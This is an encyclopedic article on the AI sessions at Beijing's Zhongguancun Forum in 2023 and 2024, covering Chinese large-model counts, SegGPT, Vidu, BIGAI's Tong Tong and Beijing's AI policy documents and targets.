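# AI sessions at Beijing's Zhongguancun Forum, 2023 to 2025

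## What the Zhongguancun Forum is and where its AI sessions fit

The Zhongguancun Forum (ZGC Forum, 中关村论坛) is a science and technology conference organised jointly by Chinese ministries, national academies and the city of Beijing. It began in 2007 and has met in most years since. It is named after Zhongguancun, the technology district in north-west Beijing. Its main event is an annual conference that lasts five or six days and covers subjects ranging from hydrogen storage to natural history museums. Artificial intelligence was on the programme well before 2023, but the AI sessions became more prominent after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Chinese laboratories began to show new models at the forum, and the city used it to announce AI policy. Officials and researchers also spoke there about general AI, its risks and who should govern it.

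### From a district's showcase to a national event

Before 1949 Zhongguancun was an obscure village. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for openness, cooperation in science & technology at ZGC Forum* (2021), planners made the surrounding suburb Beijing's cultural and educational hub in 1950, and research on semiconductors, lasers and computers took off there from 1956. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), reporters for the state news weekly *Liaowang*, write that an "electronics street" emerged in the early 1980s, and that the area became the country's first national high-tech zone in 1988 and its first "national independent innovation demonstration zone" in 2009. The 2009 status lets it try out reforms before other places do. The zone now covers 488 square kilometres across many separate parks, so "Zhongguancun" in a policy document usually means much more than the old neighbourhood. China's State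 Council (2024) reported more than 17,000 high-tech enterprises in the zone.

The forum started as this zone's showcase. Xu's *The challenge of global creativity* (2011) described its purpose as helping the zone develop "while projecting an international image". The first edition drew nearly 400 delegations from eleven countries, and by 2010 attendance had passed 2,000. The Beijing Municipal Government's *About ZGC Forum* lists no edition for 2015, 2016 or 2022. The organisers had planned a 2022 edition for late November with the theme "Open Cooperation for a Shared Future", according to China Daily's *ZGC Forum facilitates science, tech dialogue* (2022), and the 2023 forum used that theme.

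The forum's standing changed in 2019. The Ministry of Science and Technology, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology became co-sponsors with the city that year, and President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter, according to China Daily's *Zhongguancun Forum set to open in Beijing* (2019). The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the event in 2020, according to Beijing Daily's *2020 ZGC Forum to open on September 17. Highlights preview* (2020). Xi addressed the 2021 opening by video and called the forum a "state-level platform", a phrase organisers have repeated ever since.

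By 2023 the forum had eight hosts, as listed in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *2023 Zhongguancun Forum Kicks off in Beijing* (2023). The new ones were the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the commission that supervises state-owned companies, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The organisers' notice for 2025 (ZGC Forum, 2025) names seven hosts and does not explain why the industry ministry is missing.

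City bodies, mainly the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission and the Administrative Commission of Zhongguancun Science Park, do much of the practical work. The two commissions, which share a director, also draft much of Beijing's AI policy, so the city can time policies for release at the forum.

### The parts of an annual conference, and who decides what appears in them

In 2019 the organisers described the format as "1+18+1+1": an opening ceremony with a plenary session, 18 parallel forums, an exhibition and a launch event for major achievements. The forum added a technology trade fair in 2020. By 2023 it had grown to more than 150 events, including 55 parallel forums, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to host 2023 Zhongguancun Forum, highlighting achievements, tech cooperation* (2023).

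Political leaders address the opening, in person or by message. Xi sent messages in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Beijing Daily's *Ding Xuexiang and Yin Li Address the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reported that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the most recent opening, in March 2026. Such speeches set the general line on openness and self-reliance, and seldom concern a particular AI system.

Parallel forums are themed sessions with their own organisers, speakers and announcements. For example, four city and district-level technology and communications bodies sponsored a 2019 session on 5G, and a research academy for the telecoms sector ran it, according to China Daily's *2019 Zhongguancun "5G Empowers Future Industries" parallel forum held* (2019). In 2023, 19 foreign government departments, international organisations and institutions ran 13 of the parallel forums, according to the Beijing Municipal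 Government (2023). Much of the content therefore probably depends on each session's organisers and the laboratories they invite, and the eight hosts do not necessarily endorse what is announced there.

The forum has a separate section for releasing achievements, though releases also happen inside parallel forums. Beijing Jiaotong University's *2023中关村论坛* (2023) lists the section's contents as original research results, research reports, international projects and policy measures. Du (2019), in *Policies and projects released during 2019 Zhongguancun Forum*, reported that the announcements that year included new city measures on AI. The municipal description of the section includes no procedure for choosing what to release.

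The trade fair has a written selection procedure. The ZGC International Technology Trade Fair's call for entries for 2025, *2025中关村国际技术交易大会《百项国际技术交易创新项目榜单》、《百项新技术新产品榜单》、重大签约项目及企业需求征集通知*, invites companies and institutes to apply for two lists of a hundred entries each. To qualify for the international technology trade list, a project must be ready to attend the fair, cross borders and be traded. Experts then give about 50% of the score to technical innovation, 40% to commercial value and 10% to the core team. Applicants describe their own technology and promise that the description is true. The form has a question about risk, with examples such as unreliable technology, patent infringement, market competition and policy changes, but not harm to users or the public. A place on the list is evidence that experts found an application commercially promising, which is much weaker evidence than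 a test of the product.

The start-up competition works in a similar way but has more state money. Under the call for its seventh round, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *第七届中关村国际前沿科技大赛项目征集通知*, ministries and academies have a guiding role and the two city commissions run the competition. AI is one of several fields it covers. According to the call, the city had given more than 600 million yuan to 175 companies through the competition since 2017.

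The 2023 forum also had an exhibition, which the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) said beforehand would cover 27,000 square metres. By 2025 the organisers no longer counted exhibitions as a separate section of the forum.

The organisers publish totals when the forum closes. The 2023 totals included 129 signed projects worth more than 81 billion yuan and over 30 new scientific and technical achievements. These figures count signatures and announcements and don't measure how much money anyone later spent.

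In 2023 the organisers spread the AI sessions over several days. The programme from the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) lists a forum on an open AI ecosystem on 26 May, forums on large models and on AI in education on 28 May, and one on AI-driven research on 30 May. (A large model, 大模型, is a neural network with very many parameters, the internal numbers set during training. Developers train it on broad data and adapt it to many tasks.) The trade fair also had an AI session, and the exhibition included an exchange meeting on ChatGPT. From 2024 the organisers grouped such sessions into an AI Day.

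The forum's name also covers events outside the annual conference. The publisher Cell Press has run a conference series under the forum's name since 2019, including one edition on AI and brain science, and in 2022 a city official promised monthly events. The name is sometimes applied loosely. China Daily (2023) described the city's AI industry conference of 13 February 2023, held three months before the forum opened, as part of that year's forum. The Beijing Municipal Government's own notice, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation and Development Conference to Commence* (2023), listed five hosts, including the district of Mentougou, but did not mention the forum.

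### What the record consists of

Most published information about the forum comes from its organisers. Municipal websites carry programmes and summaries, often taken from the organisers' social media accounts or Beijing newspapers, and the national state press reports on speeches. Trade and independent outlets cover the AI sessions less. Few full transcripts seem to be public, so the available record of a talk is usually a few sentences chosen by a reporter or press office.

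A programme alone is weak evidence of what took place, since the 2023 one carried a notice that activities would continue to change. Superlatives also need care. Economic Daily's *北京加快建设人工智能创新策源地* (2023) called the Beijing model Wudao 2.0 the largest in the world, while Guo and colleagues, writing a year later, said only that it was the largest when it was released. The record is fairly good on what organisers announced and when, but poor on questions from the floor, disagreement and anything that went badly.

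### Three institutions and two ambiguous words

Wudao came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a city-backed non-profit laboratory. BAAI turned to large models in the second half of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and assembled a team of over 100 people. Wudao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, which is a rough measure of a model's size but a poor indicator of how well it works.

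The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI, 通研院) was also founded in 2020. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) says that the city and the science and education ministries jointly supported its creation. Its founder and director is Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), a research institute under the Ministry of Science and Technology, studies AI and reports on it.

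The term 通用人工智能, the "general AI" in BIGAI's name, is hard to translate into English. It can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with something like the range of a human mind, or general-purpose AI, a system useful for many tasks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, chose "general AI" when it translated the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Municipal Implementation Plan for Promoting the Innovative Development of Future Industries* (2023). According to a translator's note, Chinese writers usually use the term to mean a broadly capable form of AI, not one that resembles human cognition.

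Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, takes the opposite view of Chinese policy. He argues that AGI has been a state goal since the 2017 AI plan, at first implicitly, and that the spread of ordinary applications complements that goal. Some of his evidence is weak. He counts a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" in Inner Mongolia, with more than 120 enterprises, as a step toward AGI, but it sounds more like general-purpose software for industry. His stronger evidence is BIGAI's research programme and the municipal measures that Beijing released on 30 May 2023, which mention new paths to 通用人工智能 through brain-inspired systems and embodied ones (AI that acts through a body, such as a robot's).

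Probably neither reading holds for every speaker. In a city plan that lists general AI beside 6G and the metaverse, the term most likely refers to an industry, while Zhu's institute uses it to mean something closer to AGI. Some speakers make their meaning clear. Zhang Yaqin, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), said in June 2023 that generative AI offered a route to AGI. Tsinghua AIR's report of his talk, *2023夏季达沃斯|张亚勤:AI时代要给创业者、科研人员、企业更多信心* (2023), reverses the usual word order to 人工通用智能 and adds the English abbreviation.

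The word *anquan* (安全) is also easy to misread because it means both safety and security. "AI *anquan*" may refer to censorship of content, protection of data, defence against hackers or loss of control over a powerful system, and English versions use either word with little consistency. A bilingual report of February 2023, China Daily's *北京:支持头部企业打造对标ChatGPT的大模型* (2023), describes the city as exploring governance of AI "security". The same newspaper used "safety" when it covered national rules in July. In the 2023 forum programme, "security" appears in the title of only one parallel forum, which was about data.

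### Early 2023

Jiang's *Beijing to host artificial intelligence conference amid ChatGPT frenzy* described widespread excitement in China over ChatGPT and competition among Chinese cities to host AI events. Shanghai had run its World AI Conference since 2018, and Shenzhen and Tianjin had their own events. Zhang later counted nearly a hundred new generative AI companies in China over about six months. BAAI's director, Huang Tiejun, told Strait Metropolis Daily (2023) in March that ChatGPT might become a new kind of operating system, and that competition over large models and the software and hardware around them would dominate the information industry for a decade.

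Beijing responded at the February conference with a white paper from its Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. The paper said the city would support leading companies in building a large model "benchmarked against ChatGPT", in TechNode's translation, and an open-source framework. It also promised more computing power and training data. The sentence about ChatGPT names no companies or funding amount, and gives no test for whether a model has matched it. By the bureau's count, Beijing already had 1,048 core AI companies in October 2022, 29% of the national total, and 60% of the country's core technical AI staff.

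The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission was less flattering in its draft AI plan for 2023 to 2025, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*. The draft listed too little original innovation, dependence on others for some key technologies, a shortage of top researchers and fragmented commercial use.

The number of models that companies registered with the authorities and put online is a partial measure of what followed. By the spring of 2024, China had 107 such models, according to Guo and colleagues, and 47 of them came from Zhongguancun. Registration permits a launch but does not show that any of the 47 equalled ChatGPT.

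The 2023 forum met in late May, while China was still writing its national rules on generative AI services. The authorities published draft measures for comment in April, issued the interim measures on 13 July and brought them into force on 15 August. Cao (2023), in *Measures issued for managing generative AI services*, reported 24 articles from seven authorities, including the internet regulator. Three of the seven, the planning commission and the ministries of science and of industry, were also hosts of the forum. The measures ban AI output that subverts state power, incites the overthrow of the socialist system or damages national unity, as well as terrorist, extremist, violent, pornographic and fake content. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it and adjust how it trains the model. Lawyers whom Cao interviewed thought the final text gave more support to research than the April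 draft had.

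## 2023: a count of large models, SegGPT and Beijing's policy for general AI

The 2023 AI sessions opened on 26 May with the forum on an open AI ecosystem, where speakers discussed how far China lagged and whether open source could help it catch up. Two days later, ISTIC published a count of Chinese large models, which made the country look much stronger. At the closing ceremony on 30 May, the organisers honoured an image model from BAAI, and the city announced two policy documents on AI.

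### The argument over open source

Mei Jianping, deputy head of the science ministry's high-technology department, said China's AI industry had grown fast, driven by its applications, but was still considerably behind the international leaders in basic algorithms, key hardware and software, and the surrounding ecosystem. Peng (2023) reported the remark in *补齐短板 打造人工智能开源生态* for China Securities Journal. The ministry was encouraging state-funded projects to share their results and was building a national network to pool computing power.

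Wang Huaimin, who chairs the China Computer Federation's open-source committee, made the main case for openness. Open source had already proved competitive in chips, operating systems and databases. Wang argued that the same would happen with large models, because they improve through rapid iteration and need many developers, and cited an internal Google document in support. OpenAI had closed its GPT models, but Meta had opened LLaMA and quickly attracted developers, much as Linux once did. The comparison is a bit generous to Meta, because the first LLaMA licence allowed only research, while anyone may use Linux commercially.

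Zhou Bin of Huawei said the company had adapted nine open models to its Ascend chips and MindSpore software, which would spare its partners much of the cost of starting out. This is relevant to the hardware gap that Mei described, because engineers can move an open model to a Chinese chip without its owner's help. Yang Zaifei, who runs the software company Haizhi, described power-grid projects that paired an open model with a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them. The model extracts facts cheaply, while the graph is more reliable and easier to explain than the model. Another company, Speechocean, released a dataset of speech, audio, video and text.

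Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, was more cautious. He told China Daily that open source deserved support but that Chinese companies could not rely on it too much. Open models could not match the best closed foreign ones, he said, so a company that built on them would have the same limits. Foreign developers might also stop releasing their technology, and it was risky to fine-tune (further train) a model trained abroad for a country with a different culture and laws. Lee wanted companies to develop their own technology quickly, as a "moat".

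Lee and Wang disagreed less than it seems. Much of Lee's warning was about dependence on foreign models, and Wang wanted China to build its own open ones. Chinese developers have since built them. Beijing Daily's *活力中国调研行丨产业规模再创新高，AI“第一城”群星闪耀* (2026) reports that Zhipu, a company that came out of Tsinghua University, took first place among the world's open models with its GLM series. This removes much of the worry about foreign suppliers, but it doesn't settle the point about a ceiling, because the ranking leaves out closed models.

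### Nine Chinese models or 79

The programme scheduled the forum on large models for 28 May, and *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (Jin, 2023) gives the same date for ISTIC's report. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI application to real economy* (2023) quoted three speakers that day without naming their sessions: Baidu's chief executive Robin Li, the language researcher Zhou Ming and ISTIC's director Zhao Zhiyun. Li said that applications built on large models could serve transport and energy. Zhou, a former vice president of Microsoft Research Asia, wanted models to reach industry faster and saw China's advantage in the many places it could use them. In keeping with that view, the exhibition showed delivery and reception robots and a robotic arm for bone surgery, which follows a plan that software computes from 3D images.

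Zhao's institute had counted at least 79 Chinese large models. Wang had given a very different number two days earlier.

| | Wang Huaimin | ISTIC |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model counted | 10 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
| Area | World, previous five years | China |
| Total | About 45 | At least 79 |
| Breakdown | 32 US, 9 Chinese, 4 European | 38 from Beijing, 20 from Guangdong |
| Open source | 15 US, 5 Chinese | More than half |

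With Wang's threshold of 10 billion parameters, China had a fifth of the world's large models and fewer than a third as many as the United States. ISTIC used a threshold of 1 billion and counted 79 models in China. If both counts were complete, about 70 of those 79 would have between 1 and 10 billion parameters. Neither was complete, since Wang's figure was approximate and ISTIC described its own as partial, but most of the 79 probably had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

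Wang's count would leave out Tsinghua's ChatGLM-6B, which ISTIC ranked first for open-source influence, because it has only six billion parameters (the "6B" in its name). Jin gives third place to Baidu's Ernie Bot, but that chatbot was a closed product, so the ranking more likely refers to the wider Ernie family of models.

Zhao also said that China and the United States together had more than 80% of the world's large models. Wang's count is consistent with this (41 of 45), but American models alone made up 71% of the total, which the joint share doesn't show. Zhao did say that China had to narrow the gap.

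ISTIC found large-model projects in 14 provincial-level regions. The regions with the most models, including Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai, had also bought the most AI servers in the previous three years. Most of the work was on language, with few models for vision or speech. Universities and companies did too little joint research. Dai Qionghai, an engineer at Tsinghua, said in China Daily's *China accelerating development of large language models* (2023) that China had become the largest market for AI applications but still lagged in basic technology and talent. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences estimated in Global Times' *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023) that Chinese large models were one to two years behind ChatGPT.

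Zhao also said China should coordinate its resources better, speed up basic research and "actively participate in global AI governance" so that large models would develop in an orderly way. In China Daily's account, the remark on governance is a single clause in a passage about catching up, and it mentions no particular risk or institution.

### How SegGPT works

At the closing ceremony the organisers presented 20 major achievements in science and technology, including SegGPT. It was one of five technologies to receive "world-class status", according to CGTN's *20 key scientific achievements praised at 2023 ZGC Forum* (2023). Wang, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) had posted their paper, *SegGPT: Segmenting Everything In Context*, in early April, nearly eight weeks before the ceremony, so Global Times' *ZGC Forum unveils major achievements, signaling China’s focus on sci-tech innovation*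 (2023) is wrong about SegGPT when it describes the 20 achievements as newly unveiled.

BAAI's SegGPT takes in images and produces images, although China Daily described it as a large language model. Its main network has about 300 million parameters, too few for ISTIC's count of large models, let alone Wang's.

Segmentation means marking which pixels in a picture belong to which object. Older systems usually learn a fixed list of categories, such as cars and people, and need new training for anything else. SegGPT works from an example. To find the zebras in a photograph, a user supplies a second photograph in which they have already painted the zebras in one colour. The software joins the two photographs into one picture, then makes a matching picture from the painted example and a blank space. The model fills in the blank, giving the zebras in the new photograph the same colour as those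 in the example. The user doesn't need to supply the word "zebra", and the model needs no further training.

BAAI trained the model to do this by hiding patches of painted pictures and having it restore them. Painter, an earlier BAAI model, learned in a similar way but with a fixed colour for each category, so it could memorise that a certain shade meant sky. For SegGPT, the researchers picked new random colours for every training sample, so the model could find the right answer only by comparing the images. Users can give several examples at once. The software either arranges them in a grid or processes them separately and averages the model's internal features. In a video, earlier frames can serve as examples for later ones.

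The paper's main measure is the overlap between the predicted area and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 100. On COCO-20i, a common test of segmentation from few examples, SegGPT scored 56.1 with one example and 67.9 with five. Those results are less impressive because the test's categories also occurred in its training data. FSS-1000 is the better test, because it covers a thousand categories and BAAI did not train SegGPT on it. SegGPT scored 85.6 with one example and 89.3 with five, a few points below the best specialised models, which were trained on that dataset. It did worse on ADE20K, a standard test with 150 fixed categories, scoring 39.6 against Painter's 49.9. The researchers blamed the random colours, which make training harder.

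### The two policy documents

At the closing ceremony, the city announced a set of 21 measures for general AI and a plan for the AI industry from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023) dates the measures to 23 May, so the city had probably approved them a week before it presented them.

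The measures followed a call in late April from the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member top body, to pay attention to general AI and prevent risk. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, this was the first time a published summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted general AI.

The Beijing Municipal Government's English summary sorts the 21 measures into five groups: three on computing power, three on data, five on models, six on applications and four on regulation. The applications cover government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, self-driving cars and city management. That list suits general-purpose AI better than AGI, the term used in the city's English text. CSET's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* translates the term as "general purpose"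 AI. The measure that Johnson cites as evidence of a push for AGI does have longer-term aims, and it also calls for a basic theory of general AI.

Heide notes that one of the documents described the need for computing power as "urgent", and links the shortage to American export controls on chips. The city planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre, and to draw on neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. It also planned large Chinese-language training sets and a platform where specialists could help label them.

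The second document is the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), which has 16 tasks and covers the whole industry. By 2025 the city wanted a core AI industry of 300 billion yuan, growth of more than 10% a year and a wider industry of over 1 trillion yuan. It also wanted five to ten new unicorns (private start-ups worth over a billion dollars), more than 10,000 high-level scholars and a "prototype" of general AI. Domestic chips and software frameworks were to gain a much larger share of the market, and officials would steer model developers toward Chinese chips.

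### What the documents contain on regulation and safety

Under both documents, supervision is to be "inclusive and prudential" (包容审慎), a stock phrase in Chinese regulation for letting a new industry develop while monitoring it. The measures would introduce a trial of this approach in key parts of the Zhongguancun zone. City officials would keep in regular contact with developers and help them through two existing procedures, the security assessment and the filing of algorithms. Heide explains that the assessment applies to models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning those that can sway public opinion on a large scale. In this procedure, *anquan* therefore refers mainly to political and social stability.

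The measures list content review as a research topic, among the tools for cleaning and labelling training data. The city would also clarify responsibilities for data security, strengthen its management and better protect personal data. The official English has "principles and codes of conduct in scientific activities" where the Chinese draft of the plan has 科技伦理, the ethics of science and technology, so the ethics provisions are easy to miss. The measures offer a public service platform and training in ethics review. The plan adds a panel of experts to re-examine the outcome of ethics reviews for high-risk research. Under the plan's task on trustworthy AI, the city would support work on robust, explainable, fair and safe systems and grade them by level and category.

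Heide also found, in the measures and a companion plan for industry partnerships, that the city wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop tests for models and more research on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which means getting a model to do what people intend. Alignment is central to AI safety research, but it also makes chatbots follow instructions, so a city that only wanted better products would fund it too. The official English summaries of the measures and the 2023–2025 plan do not mention intent alignment.

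The 2023–2025 plan changed little after the spring consultation. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's note on the draft already included the 16 tasks and the figures for the size of the industry. Two goals became more modest, judging by China Daily's account of the final version. The draft aimed for Beijing's theoretical framework for AI to lead the field by 2025, while the final plan aimed only for it to be "essentially established". The draft also promised important progress on "laws and regulations" for AI, which the final plan changed to "policy measures". The final plan promotes a lenient approach to supervision and commits the city to setting up an expert panel on ethics, both of which the draft would only "explore".

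### Whether Beijing met its targets

The city comfortably passed its main target. Beijing's AI industry was worth more than 450 billion yuan in 2025, 50% more than planned, according to city figures in Beijing Youth Daily's *北京何以打造“人工智能第一城”* (2026). A report by the city's social sciences academy puts the core industry specifically at about 450 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *《北京数字经济发展报告（2025—2026）》发布 2025年人工智能核心产业规模约4500亿元* (2026). The target was rather easy, since it required growth of a little over 10% a year, and Jin reports that China's core AI industry had grown by 18% in 2022.

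Other results are harder to match with their targets. Beijing had about 40 AI unicorns and more than 2,500 core AI companies, up from 1,048 in October 2022, but the 40 may include companies that were already unicorns when the plan began. Its 15,000 "AI scholars" exceed the goal of 10,000 "high-level scholars" only if the city counts both groups in the same way. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) puts the city's computing capacity for AI at 60,000 petaflops in 2025, more than half of it added that year, but does not break it down into domestic and foreign chips. None of these reports gives the size of the wider industry, which was to exceed 1 trillion yuan. The draft plan contained no test for deciding whether a prototype of general AI had appeared.

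The city has since raised its target. An action plan of January 2026 calls for a core industry of more than 1 trillion yuan within two years, according to Wang (2026), a reporter for China City News. The city's goal for 2026 is 550 billion yuan. If the industry only just reaches that, it will have to grow by more than 80% in 2027 to pass 1 trillion.

Legislation has moved more slowly than the industry. The city's digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030 keeps the "inclusive and prudential" approach and lists a local AI law as work still to do. The plan is more specific about safety than the 2023 documents. The city now intends to build a laboratory where specialists attack and defend AI systems, monitor the risk of model failure, and protect people's right to have an algorithm's decision explained and to appeal against it.

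## 2024: the first AI Day, Vidu, Tong Tong and calls for a global governance body

The 2024 conference ran from 25 to 29 April and was the first with a day devoted to AI. The main session of this AI Day (人工智能主题日), on 27 April, was the Future AI Pioneer Forum (未来人工智能先锋论坛). Much of the attention there went to Vidu, which makes videos from written descriptions, and Tong Tong, a virtual child. A city official also announced new funding for AI.

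The conference had moved to a permanent venue, the Zhongguancun International Innovation Center, where a humanoid robot answered questions at the information desk. Zheng (2024), a reporter for China City News, reported nearly 120 events. The agenda from the Beijing Municipal Government (2024) included 60 parallel forums, and AI also featured widely outside the AI Day. For example, an engineer spoke on 26 April about large models in factories, and the trade fair had a launch event for AI and chips. The AI Day was still running in 2026, with six parallel sessions besides its core forum, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026).

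### The Pioneer Forum

More than 200 researchers and business people attended the Pioneer Forum, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology, gave an opening speech, as did officials from Beijing and its Haidian district, where many of the city's universities and AI companies are based.

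Zhang Qi, who ran Microsoft's AI business in the Asia-Pacific region, traced the new era of AI to two advances. People could now use a computer in their own language, and a "reasoning engine" could find and digest information for them. Wang, Song and Zhang (2024) reported for China Electronics News that he expected further work to go in three directions. Cognitive AI would take on more complex tasks, sometimes with several AI agents working together. Embodied AI would control cars, robots and other hardware, and scientific AI would speed up research. As an example of scientific AI, he described a search through 32 million candidate materials for a battery that needs much less lithium. The search took 80 hours, and Zhang Qi said it would have taken more than 20 years without AI. The 80 hours covered only the screening by computer, and chemists still had to make and test the material.

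Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, also talked about agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings, decide what to do and act toward a goal. He said Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, had gained more than 200 million users since the authorities approved its public release in August 2023.

Fourteen organisations founded the Zhongguancun AI Industry Alliance at the session. They included BAAI, BIGAI, three universities, CAICT, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu. Haidian's government and a development body for the area initiated the alliance, and the two city commissions that run much of the forum were to guide it. The alliance planned to work on algorithms, data and chips, spread the use of AI, train people, and help draft policy and industry norms.

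### How Vidu works

ShengShu Technology, which Tsinghua University researchers founded in March 2023, developed Vidu with the university. Vidu turns a text description into a 1080p video of up to 16 seconds, according to Xinhua's *China-developed text-to-video large AI model unveiled in Beijing* (2024). In one clip shown at the launch, a ship in a painter's studio sails through waves toward the camera.

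Vidu is a diffusion model. To train such a model, developers add random noise to real videos and have a neural network predict the noise. The network receives the noisy video, a number indicating how much noise was added and a text description of the scene. Training reduces the gap between the predicted and actual noise over many examples, at every level from slight graininess to pure static. To make a new video, the software starts with static and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise until a clean video remains, with the text guiding each step. Vidu does this on a compressed version of the video, which takes much less computing, and then expands the result to full size.

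Most earlier diffusion models used a U-Net, a network built from convolutions, which are operations that each process a small neighbourhood of pixels. A U-Net shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again, and "long skip connections" carry fine detail directly from the first half of the network to the second.

In September 2022 a team that included ShengShu's chief scientist, Zhu Jun, proposed replacing the U-Net with a Transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. Their design, U-ViT, cuts the noisy picture into patches and treats each patch as a token, as a language model treats a piece of a word. The text and the noise level also become tokens, and any token can draw on information from any other. U-ViT keeps the U-Net's long skip connections, with six in a 13-block network. *All are Worth Words* (2022) reports that U-ViT did at least as well in tests as U-Nets of similar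 size. It also found that the skip connections were crucial, but that the shrinking and enlarging were often unnecessary.

For video, each patch also covers a short stretch of time. Transformers accept sequences of different lengths, so ShengShu could train Vidu on clips of many lengths and have it produce anything from a single image to a 16-second clip. Many earlier systems could make only about four seconds of video. Zhu said Vidu generates the whole clip in one pass, without first making a few frames and then filling the gaps. People could not have described all the training videos by hand, so the team trained a separate model to do it. Vidu's software also rewrites a user's request before the video model receives it.

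### Whether Vidu matched Sora

OpenAI had previewed its own video model, Sora, in February 2024, and the Chinese press quickly called Vidu a Chinese Sora. ShengShu stressed that it had proposed U-ViT before the similar architecture that Sora uses, but being first would not make Vidu's videos as good as Sora's.

The evidence that Vidu matches Sora in quality is weak. The abstract of the technical report, *Vidu* (2024), describes Vidu as "on par with Sora", but the comparison supports only the weaker wording that the two are comparable "to some extent". Sora was not yet public, so the researchers took two of OpenAI's published prompts, one about a stack of old televisions and one about a car on a mountain road, and placed frames from the two models' videos side by side. They gave no scores and asked no independent viewers to judge. OpenAI had presumably chosen its best clips, and the ShengShu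 team does not say how many attempts its own took. Sora's longest clips ran to a minute, nearly four times Vidu's limit.

Launch coverage praised Vidu for following the laws of physics, but the team acknowledged in its technical report that details were sometimes wrong and that objects sometimes interacted in physically impossible ways. The team expected a larger model to fix this. Vidu was probably a clear advance on the four-second generators and one of the closest rivals to Sora at the time, but two prompts are too few to establish that it was as good as Sora.

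ShengShu opened Vidu to users worldwide in July 2024. When a later version, Vidu Q3, came out in January 2026, it placed second in a ranking of video models by the testing company Artificial Analysis (Zhong, 2026, *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元*). The ranking is better evidence than the 2024 comparison because it comes from outside the company, but it concerns a much newer model. In July 2026 ShengShu released Vidu S1, which lets users talk to a generated character and direct the video by voice for as long as they like. It runs at 540p, a lower resolution than the 2024 model's (TMTPost, 2026, *生数科技发布实时交互新模型 Vidu S1*).

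Investors put nearly 6 billion yuan into ShengShu between February and July 2026, and by August the company was considering a Hong Kong stock market listing. Its rival Kling raised more, almost $3 billion in a single round, according to Economic Information Daily's *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026). ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 makes 30-second clips.

### Tong Tong, a virtual child with adjustable values

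Tong Tong (通通) looks like a girl of three or four with a pink hairpin. BIGAI showed her on AI Day and at the forum's exhibition. Staff can change her behaviour by raising or lowering her values, without giving her a specific task. If they reduce her "fullness", she looks for food. If they increase her "tidiness", she picks up bottles from the floor, according to a staff member in *Impact of AI felt throughout five-day event* (Yuan Shenggao, 2024).

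BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) describes the design as two linked systems. V, the "heart" (心), is a value function, a formula that scores how much the agent wants a given state. U, or "reason" (理), represents the state and rules of the physical world and of society. V drives U. An agent that values tidiness gives a messy room a low score, so it sets itself the task of cleaning and uses what it knows about bottles and bins to do it. The software combines neural networks with probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic.

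Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's director, contrasts this with large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of data. His slogan is "small data, big tasks". He wants an agent to learn from limited experience while pursuing its own goals, as a child does. In an interview summarised by Yuan Yuan (2025) in *Song-Chun Zhu*, he argued that China should try several routes to general AI, including models of human cognition, rather than simply follow the American emphasis on data and computing power.

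Tong Tong's small computing budget fits the argument. BIGAI said that her daily training used no more than ten Nvidia A100 chips, while developers of leading language models used thousands of such chips. The figures are not quite comparable, because "daily training" may leave out the work of building her simulated home and training any earlier models, and a chatbot has to cover far more subjects than a child in a virtual house.

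The demonstration with the bottles is also less remarkable than it sounds, because a programmer can get such behaviour with a list of needs and a list of actions that satisfy them. Characters in The Sims, a computer game from 2000, look for food when hungry and clean up if the player has made them neat. Zhu's theory would gain much more support if Tong Tong coped with objects and tasks that her developers had not prepared for. BIGAI says she can generalise and learns more efficiently than data-driven models, but changing her tidiness does not test either claim.

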